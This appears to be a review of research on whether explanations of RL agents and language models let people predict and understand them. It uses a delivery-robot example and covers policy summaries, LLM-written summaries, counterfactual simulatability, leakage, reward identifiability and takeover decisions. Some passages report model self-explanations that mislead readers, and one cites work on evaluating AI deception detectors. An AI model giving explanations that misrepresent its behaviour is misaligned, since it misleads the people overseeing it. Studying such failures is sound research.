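Suppose the delivery robot met mud with a short detour 50 times. It went around 45 times and drove through the other 5 times, when a van blocked the detour. The text may list "mud and a short detour" under both actions, which a buyer would find contradictory. The rules give "around" a weight of 0.9 and "through" a weight of 0.1, so they predict "around" and are right 45 times out of 50. The paper counts such duplicate conditions separately because they can confuse people even when the rules work well.

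The researchers compared the rules' actions with the recorded ones. These are averages over the four simulations:

| Levels per feature | Conditions in the text | States no rule covers | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.1% | 74.7% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 20.3 | 5.0% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| 7 | 20.6 | 6.7% | 79.4% | 76.4% | 74.3% |

Going from two levels to five makes the text longer but more accurate, particularly for the less common actions. Adding more than five mostly leaves more states uncovered. With too few levels, an explanation can be empty. An older method that allows only two produced no text for the car or the pole, because there was at least one action that the agent took in every combination of levels, so no condition set that action apart.

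The researchers also let the rules control the simulations. As with other reconstructions, accuracy was a poor guide to reward. For the car, the most accurate rules matched 93.7% of the agent's actions and got the car up the hill in at least some runs. For the pole, rules that matched about 73% of the actions earned only 17% of the highest reward. In the phone network, six-level rules were more accurate than two-level rules (80.2% against 70.4%) but earned less reward (10.10 against 10.88; the agent earned 11.08).

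These accuracies probably overstate what a person could predict from the text. The researchers scored the rules on the same recordings they had used to write the explanations, not on held-out states. The rules also contain the exact boundary between "low" and "high", which the explanations leave out. The conversion is this simple only because a template produced the text. With free prose, someone would first have to decide what each sentence means.

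### Summaries written by a language model

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, write the explanation freely. A simple program describes each recorded observation and action in words, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left. The model then reads 50 episodes of these captions and summarizes the agent's habits. Because its output varies, the researchers generate ten summaries and compare their meanings numerically. They pick one at a moderate distance from the average, since the closest tend to be too general and the farthest too specific.

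Some of the resulting sentences help a reader predict what the agent will do. According to one summary, an agent that can see only nearby tiles follows the wall on its right and moves forward until something blocks its way. A reader could apply this in an unfamiliar room. Another summary gives the number of steps the agent takes to finish, 15 to 25, which doesn't help anyone predict its next move.

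In *From Actions to Words*, an extended version of the work, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) checked for false sentences by asking experts to watch two-minute videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The experts then judged any points in the language model's summaries that they had not made themselves. With half credit for partial matches, the language model's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84% of the language model's points. For example, every expert rejected the claim that an agent often checks neighboring tiles for walls, though a buyer would have no reason to doubt that claim more than the others.

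The same project compared the text with video summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important moments. The 192 participants first watched a longer video of an agent, then rated both kinds of summary. Of them, 75.5% rated the text as the better guide to the agent's behavior.

In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents ($p$ = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Estimated accuracy was higher with one format for two agents and with the other format for the third. For the agent that sees only nearby tiles, people with the text were more confident ($p = 0.0008$) but not significantly more accurate.

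Some participants preferred the text because it explained why the agent made odd turns. But the language model was given only a record of what happened, so any reasons in the text were guesses. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent an explanation is, the harder it is to tell whether it is faithful.

Picking out the right agent is a more objective test than stating a preference, but neither tests policy reconstruction. One of the three agents moved at random, and a reader could recognize it from the word "unstructured" without being able to predict any of its moves. To test reconstruction, the researchers could show people an agent in a new room and ask what it does next. One group would have read the text, another would have watched the highlights, and a third would have seen neither.

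### An earlier study that asked for predictions

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to predict an agent's behavior. Their method trains an extra model for each source of reward to estimate how strongly that source affects each state. If someone asks why the agent went up rather than down, the program compares the two routes and produces a sentence saying, for instance, that going down leads past dangerous blue obstacles.

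In their first experiment, 81 people saw an agent in a grid with a goal and some colored shapes. They had to predict whether it would go up or down, without knowing which shapes it avoided. The researchers made sure the first prediction was wrong by choosing the dangerous shape afterward. Everyone then saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also got an explanation. The participants then made two more predictions in new grids with the same dangerous shape.

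| Explanation | People who got both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Sentence about dangers and goals | 86% |
| Average expected reward of each route | 67% |
| Map of expected rewards | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so people learned a good deal just from seeing the agent's earlier choices. People given the sentences did significantly better than people given no explanation. They also did better than people given the other two kinds of explanation, but not significantly, which is unsurprising with about 20 people per group. The task also suited sentences, because people only needed to know which shape was dangerous, and the sentence named it.

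The sentences could still be wrong about the agent, since they came from the extra models and not from its policy. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues used those models to choose actions, the choices matched the agent's 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one source of reward had a strong influence.

### When the agent is a language model

A language model also has a policy, in the sense that it answers each question. Unlike the delivery robot, it can write its own explanations. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed testing these explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions.

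*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim, answers "yes", and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

Chen and colleagues counted only altered questions for which the explanation should allow a confident guess. Many later studies report how much better the same reader predicts with the explanation than without it. Counterfactual simulatability is usually a narrower test than policy reconstruction, because the reader sees an explanation of one answer and predicts the answers to related questions. It works best with short answers. If the model's task is to summarize an article, an explanation won't let a reader predict the exact wording,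 but it might narrow the possibilities to summaries that mention a certain event.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, a difference that could well be chance with 700 questions. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy improved most, from 76% to 82%, when the altered question included extra background facts. It barely changed when a language model had written the altered question.

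The same study found much larger gains when language models were the readers, averaging about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Some of this may come from models not guessing until they saw an explanation. On one type of yes/no question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without an explanation, which is worse than chance. The language model and people made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions both answered, so the model was a poor substitute for human readers.

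Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most of the questions were about real records, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models acted as readers. The average normalized gain, mentioned earlier, ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

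The form of the explanation also matters. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three small models on questions about short passages. The altered question was another question about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini was the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
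|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting a sentence from the passage helped far more than fluently rewording the evidence. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, although it had no advantage over justifications given afterwards in the study with yes/no questions. The ranking therefore depends on the task and on how researchers alter the questions.

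### Text that gives away the answer

An explanation can raise the score by including the answer to the test question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the altered question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the explanation includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention this office. The reader can then predict that the model will give no answer, without learning how the model generally handles missing information.

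A related problem is that the text may help the reader understand the passage rather than the model. When the reader saw Llama's step-by-step reasoning but had to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

But Hong and Roth doubt that leaked answers alone explain why step-by-step reasoning helps. They also trained small models to copy the three models' answers, sometimes adding the explanations to the training material. Step-by-step reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the copies, even though the copies were given no explanations during the test.

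In 2020, Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed adjusting scores for leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the answer. A simple check is to show a reader the explanation without the test question and see whether the reader can name the answer. Suppose this happens for 40 out of 100 questions. On those 40, the explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and on the other 60, from 50% to 55%. The overall gain is 23 points, but 20 of them come from explanations that leaked the answer. Reporting the two groups separately shows how much of the gain comes from leakage.

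For the delivery robot, leakage depends on what the writer of the paragraph has seen. A language model that summarizes all the vendor's footage may write that the robot turns left at the post office on Elm Street, and a buyer tested on Elm Street can then copy the answer. The vendor should therefore withhold the test streets from both the writer and the buyer. A general sentence about mud is not leakage, even if it implies the answer for a particular street, because the buyer still has to apply it to that street.

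### Readers that already know similar models

Language models learn from much of the same text and often behave alike, so one model can predict another's answers without any explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show how well such prediction can work. Their program looks for unexpected behavior in models' responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompts and measures how often the behavior recurs. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

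The researchers trained two models to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior, using roughly 37,000 and 40,000 examples. Both improved considerably, but Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well without this training, seeing only the original conversation and the proposed edit. A language model's high score may therefore reflect prior knowledge of models like the one being tested.

Subtracting the score the reader gets without an explanation removes much of this effect, but the gain still depends on the reader. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behavior in words, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the claims in them were specific and confident but often wrong.

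Descriptions of a model's internal activity can mislead a strong reader too. In one case, Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned, because the name was a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Given only the conversation, Opus estimated a 56% chance that changing this setting would matter. After reading automatically generated descriptions of Gemma's internal activity, which mentioned famous streamers, it lowered its estimate to 32%. Across the test, none of the three tools for reading internal activity improved Opus's predictions.

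In a useful control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and used readers from outside both families. The normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models. In all five families, 88% to 95% of the gain remained, so any sensible explanation of the same answer would have produced most of it.

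Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained a model and a second model on the same 23,944 examples of the first model's behavior. The second model learned to predict that behavior just as well as the first. Their test compared direct predictions rather than the written explanations that Mayne and colleagues compared.

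The vendor could use the same control if a language model stands in for the buyer. Some readers would get the paragraph about this robot, some a paragraph about a different delivery robot, and some no paragraph. If the paragraph about the different robot helps as much as the one about this robot, the readers have learned about delivery robots in general rather than about this one.

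## What a score shows about faithfulness and understanding

Suppose buyers who watched the six clips correctly predict the robot's action on 90% of the test streets, while buyers who watched nothing do so on 60%. The vendor wants to advertise that the clips explain the robot faithfully and that people who watch them understand it. How far the score supports these claims depends on who the buyers were, what they already knew, and what the vendor means by "faithful" and "understand".

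### Blaming the clips for a low score

If the buyers had scored 60% with the clips as well, the clips might still have been accurate, and the buyers might have drawn the wrong lesson from them. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, ran into this problem in a pilot study with a simulated highway car. People watched a summary of one agent and had to pick that agent out from others with clearly different policies. If the summary contained a collision, people tended to match it with other scenes of collisions, regardless of the agents' speeds and lane changes. The collisions were genuine, but they seem to have distracted people from the rest of the summary.

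It is best to give the clips to several kinds of reader, since a summary can fail with one and work well with another, as the mismatch experiments showed. If a reader that knows nothing about this particular robot rebuilds its policy from the clips, they contain enough information for that way of generalizing. A failure is less informative because a different reader may still succeed, so a low score counts against the clips only after several plausible readers have failed.

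The vendor can take this reply too far. Anyone who tries hundreds of programs will eventually find one that scores well, perhaps because its assumptions happen to fit the robot. A program with a hidden copy of the policy would score 100% with any clips, or with none. The vendor should therefore choose the readers in advance. If real buyers misread the clips, they need different ones, even though the clips are accurate and a program could read them correctly.

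### Crediting the clips for a high score

A high score can come from what the reader knew beforehand. Testing some readers without the clips reveals much of this prior knowledge, but clips can also remind people of something they already know. A buyer who used to lease an older model of the robot might recognize the way it backs out of alleys in the first clip and predict everything else from memory. An evaluator comparing the two groups would attribute the whole improvement to the clips, although someone new to these robots would learn almost nothing from them.

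Some prior assumptions are unavoidable. If each of the six clips shows one state and the robot has two possible actions, the clips allow only $2^6 = 64$ combinations of actions, so a reader with a fixed way of generalizing can arrive at no more than 64 different reconstructions. But a robot with 1,000 states could have any of $2^{1000}$ policies, so the reader has to rely on assumptions to infer its actions in the states not shown.

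It matters whether those assumptions are general or specific to this robot. "Similar streets call for similar actions" could apply to any robot, so a buyer who relies on it still has to learn this robot's actions from the clips. A buyer who remembers an older model may be able to predict the actions without the clips. To find out whether buyers rely on the clips or on memory, the vendor could show some of them clips of a robot that behaves differently in the same six situations. Only buyers who rely on the clips will change their predictions.

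A very long summary causes the opposite problem, because the reader needs hardly any assumptions. If the vendor supplies 50,000 clips and a search tool, a buyer can look up the nearest match to each test street and copy the action. Suppose a share $c$ of the test streets have a near-duplicate among the clips, and the buyer guesses among $m$ actions on the rest. The expected accuracy is

$$c + \frac{1-c}{m}.$$

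With near-duplicates for 80% of the streets and four possible actions, this comes to 0.85, although the buyer has not generalized at all.

A lookup table is arguably a good explanation for some purposes. A bus timetable, for example, lets passengers predict departures without understanding how the company schedules its buses. But a timetable doesn't help with a route it doesn't list, and a buyer can't memorize 50,000 clips. A vendor who claims that people have learned a rule should keep the summary small, remove near-duplicates from the test and show that buyers do better than they would by copying the nearest clip.

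### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A reader can pass all these checks and still be wrong about what the robot is trying to do. In the mud example, a buyer who thinks the penalty for mud is 2.5 points instead of 3 still predicts the robot's action correctly on every street with a single patch.

Now put three patches in a row and let the way around add eight steps, which cost 1 point each. Driving through would cost the robot 9 points for mud, so it takes the detour. The buyer puts the cost of the mud at only 7.5 and predicts that the robot drives through. In general, with $n$ patches and a detour that adds $d$ steps, the buyer is wrong when

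$$2.5n < d < 3n.$$

Detours always add an even number of steps. No even number meets this condition for one, two or four patches, only 8 does for three, and only 14 does for five. If a detour around two patches adds six steps, the robot has no preference between the routes, so that street can't clearly expose the mistake either.

Testing on more varied streets can narrow down the mud cost. The robot's choice on a street with $n$ patches and a $d$-step detour shows whether the cost is above or below $d/n$. The robot avoids three patches when the detour adds eight steps but drives through them when it adds ten, so the cost must be between 2.67 and 3.33. These two streets are enough to rule out 2.5, but the vendor has to include them deliberately because a random sample can easily miss streets this unusual.

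Longer rows of mud could narrow the range further, but other uncertainties about the robot's rewards would remain. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions make the same behavior optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much remains uncertain even with unlimited data. One source of uncertainty is potential shaping, which turns a reward $R$ into

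$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state.

Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 inside a park and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting. The robot gains 5 points whenever it enters the park and loses 5 whenever it leaves. For deliveries that start and end outside the park, these gains and losses cancel out, so the best route does not change. A buyer who believes in these extra points will predict every delivery correctly but give a wrong answer when asked what the robot values.

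Skalse and colleagues also show that an optimal agent's trajectories reveal little about the rewards in places it never visits. If the robot never enters an industrial estate, the rewards there could be almost anything, as long as they aren't high enough to make the robot go in.

Whether such mistakes matter depends on what the reader wants to do. Skalse and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the reward is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same result. This is usually the case when predicting an agent under familiar conditions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that someone who infers rewards to imitate behavior doesn't need to find the true ones, but someone who wants to understand an agent's motives does. A high reconstruction score is therefore much better evidence of a useful imitation than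 of correctly inferred motives.

A mistake that doesn't affect predictions under one set of conditions can lead to wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose that braking on ice stops the robot half the time and lets it slide the other half. Anna believes that stopping earns the robot 4 points and sliding earns 0, while Ben believes the reverse. Both expect braking to earn 2 points on average. If driving on earns 1, both correctly predict that the robot brakes. Then the vendor fits better tires, and braking stops the robot 90% of the time. Anna now expects braking to earn 3.6 points and still predicts that the robot brakes. Ben expects braking to earn 0.4 and predicts that the robot drives on.

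Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever a change alters the probabilities of what happens next, rewards that fit the old behavior equally well can give an action any value under the new conditions. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, such as whether the robot slides. If they depend only on the state and the action, this particular uncertainty disappears. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that watching the agent under several sets of conditions also helps. In the example, a clip of the robot braking with its new tires would prove Ben wrong.

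### When the agent may not be pursuing its goals well

All these results assume that the reader knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, for instance by choosing the best route. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi^*$. They then imagine an observer who knows the whole policy and can predict every action, which is equivalent to a reconstruction accuracy of 100%. Even this observer can't tell which of the following describes the delivery robot:

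- It loses points for steps and mud, and chooses the route with the most points.
- It gains points for steps and mud, and chooses the route with the fewest.
- It values nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- It gets a point whenever it does what its policy prescribes, and looks only one step ahead.

For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. Suppose someone builds a new robot to pursue the old one's goals. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the new robot does, the old robot's behavior is compatible with some reward under which the new robot's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

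Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve this problem. The third and fourth descriptions require little beyond the policy itself, so they are about as simple as a description can be. The second is nearly as simple as the first, since it only reverses the reward and the way the planner uses it. Their paper is about inferring human preferences, and they conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't be inferred from behavior. With a robot, some of these assumptions can be checked, because the vendor can inspect its software to see whether it compares routes.

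An agent's beliefs are also unknown. If the robot never uses a certain alley, it may be avoiding the cobblestones, or its map may wrongly show a locked gate. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behavior determines an agent's model of the world. It examines which actions remain possible after a change, given everything observed so far, without settling on one model. A careful buyer could answer the same way, for example by saying that the robot might use the alley or keep avoiding it once someone resurfaces it.

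*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem with language models. Observers can usually assume that an animal has familiar drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its behavior. They are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit its behavior.

### Faithful to behavior or to the process

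A high score is much better evidence that the clips are faithful to the robot's behavior than to the process that selects its actions. The test directly measures whether a reader's expectations match the behavior. Suppose a buyer is right about all 60 streets in a random sample. If the buyer's true error rate were $q$, the chance of this would be $(1-q)^{60}$, which is below 5% when $q$ is above about 0.05. The vendor can therefore be fairly confident that the buyer is wrong about fewer than one street in 20, as long as future streets come from the same mix.

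No such calculation is possible for the process by which an agent decides. Of the two delivery robots described at the beginning, one plans its routes and the other looks up its moves in a table, but they get the same score on every test. Amir and colleagues did not intend summaries to solve this problem. They describe the aim as communicating what an agent does, not the model it uses to make decisions. This limitation is a fault only if someone presents a summary as an account of how the robot decides.

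Behavior often provides some evidence about the process that produced it. If a bridge closes and the vendor updates the robot's map, a robot that plans will take another route, while one that follows an old table will drive up to the barrier. Testing under changed conditions is useful because it can distinguish the two, but it only rules out processes that would have produced a different action. Any process that agrees with the robot in every tested state remains possible.

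To find out which process the robot uses, someone has to examine its workings or build it so that they are visible. Reward decomposition takes the second approach. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes agents that learn a separate Q-value for each source of reward $c$ and choose the action with the largest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

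In the first mud clip, the robot would score the direct route −5 for steps and −3 for mud, a total of −8. It would score the way around −7 for steps and 0 for mud, a total of −7, so it goes around. If the robot really chooses by computing these numbers, showing them to a buyer is faithful to the process in a way that a clip is not. The numbers still don't show how the neural network arrived at each of them.

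### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

There is a strong case that prediction is the core of understanding an agent. A pedestrian needs to know whether the robot will stop, whatever its reasons. Menkes and colleagues point out that people who can't predict an agent will step in too rarely, which lets it make mistakes, or too often, which wastes their effort. Many questions about reasons are also questions about prediction. Asking whether the robot turned because of the mud is much like asking what it would do on the same street without mud, and the test could include that question. On this view, if a reader predicts well but understands badly, the test covered too narrow a range of questions.

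One argument against treating accurate prediction as understanding is that people often need answers about situations nobody has tested. Suppose a robot always returns to the depot at five o'clock. A buyer who has noticed the pattern can predict the return perfectly without knowing whether it happens because the battery is running low or because a city rule bans robots in the evening. If the vendor installs a bigger battery, the buyer can't tell whether the robot will stay out longer. A test that included the new battery would reveal this gap, but no test can include every possible change. Someone who knows the cause can work out what to expect from changes outside the test.

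Conversely, someone can know what an agent values but be unable to predict what it does. Lee and colleagues note that even people who are told a robot's exact rewards may find it hard to work out its best route. For example, one of the Pac-Man agents in the study of reward decomposition earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who knew only the points might have expected it to chase ghosts.

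Gyevnar and Towers compare next-action prediction with three other tests of whether people can work out why an agent behaves as it does. The questions in this table adapt their tests to the delivery robot.

| Test | Question | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the robot turn now? | Easy to check in almost any environment | Can be easy to guess and reveals little about long plans |
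| Goal | Is it mainly saving time, saving battery or staying clean? | Easy to score, even if the environment varies | Researchers have to train an agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next minute? | Suits tasks with thousands of steps | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | What change to the street would make it turn? | Easy to check by making the change | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

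A counterfactual question can reveal the mistake of the buyer who puts the mud cost at 2.5. If asked how many extra steps a detour around three patches must take before the robot drives through them instead, this buyer would say eight, but the correct answer is ten. A next-action test reveals the same mistake only if it includes the street with the eight-step detour.

Each test also works only for some explanations. A next-action test is pointless if the explanation includes the next action, and a goal test is pointless if it describes the robot's goal. A paragraph and a set of clips may therefore need different tests, or a question that neither of them answers directly.

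Other studies measure abilities that these four tests don't cover. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, people watched videos of a car that suddenly began to behave badly and had to suggest what had triggered the change, a task similar to diagnosing a faulty robot. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback in a small grid world and then judged its updated policies.

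Predicting each agent separately may not be enough to understand how several agents coordinate. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people answered questions about how agents coordinate their tasks more accurately with summaries designed to show coordination than with diagrams that showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. Such diagrams can mislead because the most likely sequences may not occur together. For example, two robots at the entrance to a narrow alley may each enter more often than they wait or turn back, but never enter at the same time.

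The argument that prediction is the core of understanding is most convincing when the person's task is to anticipate the agent. A next-action test measures almost exactly what a pedestrian needs to know about a robot, but it leaves out most of what an engineer needs to know to repair it, so a counterfactual or fault-finding test suits the engineer better.

### From predictions to decisions

People in a prediction test only have to study the agent, while a buyer also has a business to run. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) investigated whether this difference matters. They call prediction a proxy task, a substitute for the decisions people want help with.

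Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. For half the plates, the explanation was four photographs of plates it considered similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Mistakes were often visible in the explanation, as when the system took churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries.

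In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, and predicted the system's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no help.

| Measure | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the system that were right | 0.64 | 0.64 |
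| The same, when the explanation was wrong | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| People's own decisions that were right, when the system was right | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| People's own decisions that were right, when the system was wrong | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Only the last difference was significant ($p = 0.01$). People who saw similar photographs were better at rejecting the system's wrong answers, which the prediction experiment gave no reason to expect. Preferences also reversed, from 62% for the photographs in the prediction experiment to 63% for the lists in the decision experiment, even though the lists helped people less when the system was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

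They attribute this to the lists taking more thought. People predicting the system had to think about the explanation, but people judging a plate could skip it and accept the system's answer. A smaller study supports this: when 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. The vendor should therefore be careful about asking buyers to think aloud if it wants to learn how they would use the clips at work.

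The study is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that good predictions are useless. The two kinds of explanation led to equally accurate predictions and, overall, to decisions of similar accuracy, so the experiments' results conflict only for cases where the system was wrong. Explanations also improved decisions in general. People were right 74% of the time with them, 68% with the system's answers alone and 46% without help.

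The predictions were also poor. People scored 0.64 on average, but they could see the true fat content and would have scored about 0.75 by always assuming that the system would be right. It is therefore hard to tell from these results whether people who predict a system well also use it well. A better study would measure both abilities in the same people. Unlike in policy reconstruction, people also saw explanations alongside the cases they had to predict.

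Studies of policy summaries have directly tested two uses. One is judging an agent's priorities, as a buyer might when choosing between robots. Septon and colleagues trained highway cars and Pac-Man agents with different priorities, then asked people which of two rewards mattered more to an agent, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. People saw either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or moments drawn at random. Half watched videos, and half saw still images with bars showing how much reward the agent expected from each source.

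The bars improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS videos helped more than random ones only in Pac-Man ($p = 0.002$, with 159 people in the four groups). On the highway, with 127 people, there was no significant difference. For one highway agent, which got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the share of correct answers varied widely:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
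|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 0.18 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, video | 0.26 |
| Random moments, image with bars | 0.44 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, image with bars | 0.55 |

Guessing among the three answers would give 0.33, so the videos alone did not help people recognize that this agent cared more about speed than about changing lanes. The estimates are imprecise, with margins of error of 0.10 to 0.16. Still, the bars directly show something that behavior shows only indirectly, which fits the theory that behavior only weakly determines rewards. People who saw the bars gave better answers than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Septon and colleagues did not ask people to predict actions, so their results don't show whether a summary with a high reconstruction score also helps people judge an agent's priorities.

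The other use is deciding when to take over from an agent, and here Menkes and colleagues did use a reconstruction score. In their setting, a person watches a car and can drive it for a fixed number of steps at a cost $c$. Let $V_{\text{agent}}(s)$ be the expected total reward if the agent keeps driving from state $s$, and $V_{\text{person}}(s)$ the total if the person takes over for those steps and then hands back control. Taking over is worthwhile when

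$$V_{\text{person}}(s) - c > V_{\text{agent}}(s).$$

Predicting the agent's action helps with the right-hand side, but the person also has to judge how bad that action would be and how well they themselves would drive.

Menkes and colleagues argue that for this purpose a summary shouldn't aim to reconstruct the policy equally well everywhere. If a car changes lanes for no reason on an empty road, the driver doesn't need to do anything, so a summary that teaches people to predict this wastes their time, however common empty roads are. They propose several scores for choosing summaries and have tested one of them with people on the takeover task. It trains a classifier on the summary alone and measures how much probability the classifier gives to the agent's actions in held-out trajectories $\tilde{D}$:

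$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tilde{D}} \log P(a \mid s).$$

This is reconstruction accuracy for an imitation reader, except that it uses probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers.

The car in their study drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. Each of 160 people watched a summary of five episodes, chosen to have either a high or a low score. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and picked the scene in each pair where they would take over. Only the five pairs in which the car was about to make a mistake in one scene counted. People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose better ($p = 0.02$).

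This is the most direct evidence that a better reconstruction score can lead to better decisions, though it comes from one simulated car with an obvious fault. The high-scoring summary may have worked because it showed more of the left lane. Comparing it with low-scoring summaries also doesn't show how much better people do with it than with random episodes or no episodes. People had to choose one of two scenes, whereas a real driver has to notice the problem in time and decide whether to act.

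### Claims a high score can support

If the buyers scored well, the vendor could use this table to decide what to claim and which further tests to run.

| Claim | What a high score contributes | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| These buyers can predict the robot on similar streets | Direct evidence | A large enough random sample of streets, without near-duplicates of the clips |
| They learned this from the clips | Little by itself | Scores of similar buyers who saw no clips or clips of a different robot |
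| Other people would learn as much | Evidence for people like those tested | Tests with several kinds of reader, including people new to such robots |
| They could predict the robot in snow or after an upgrade | Weak evidence | Separate tests under each new condition |
| They know what the robot values | Rules out goals that predict the wrong actions | Streets where rival goals lead to different actions, and knowledge of how the robot plans |
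| The clips show how the robot decides | Almost nothing | Inspection of the software, or a design that makes its calculations visible |
| They could find a fault or say what would change an action | Weak evidence | Fault-finding and counterfactual questions |
| They will make better decisions with the robot | A reason to expect it | A trial in which people make those decisions with and without the clips |
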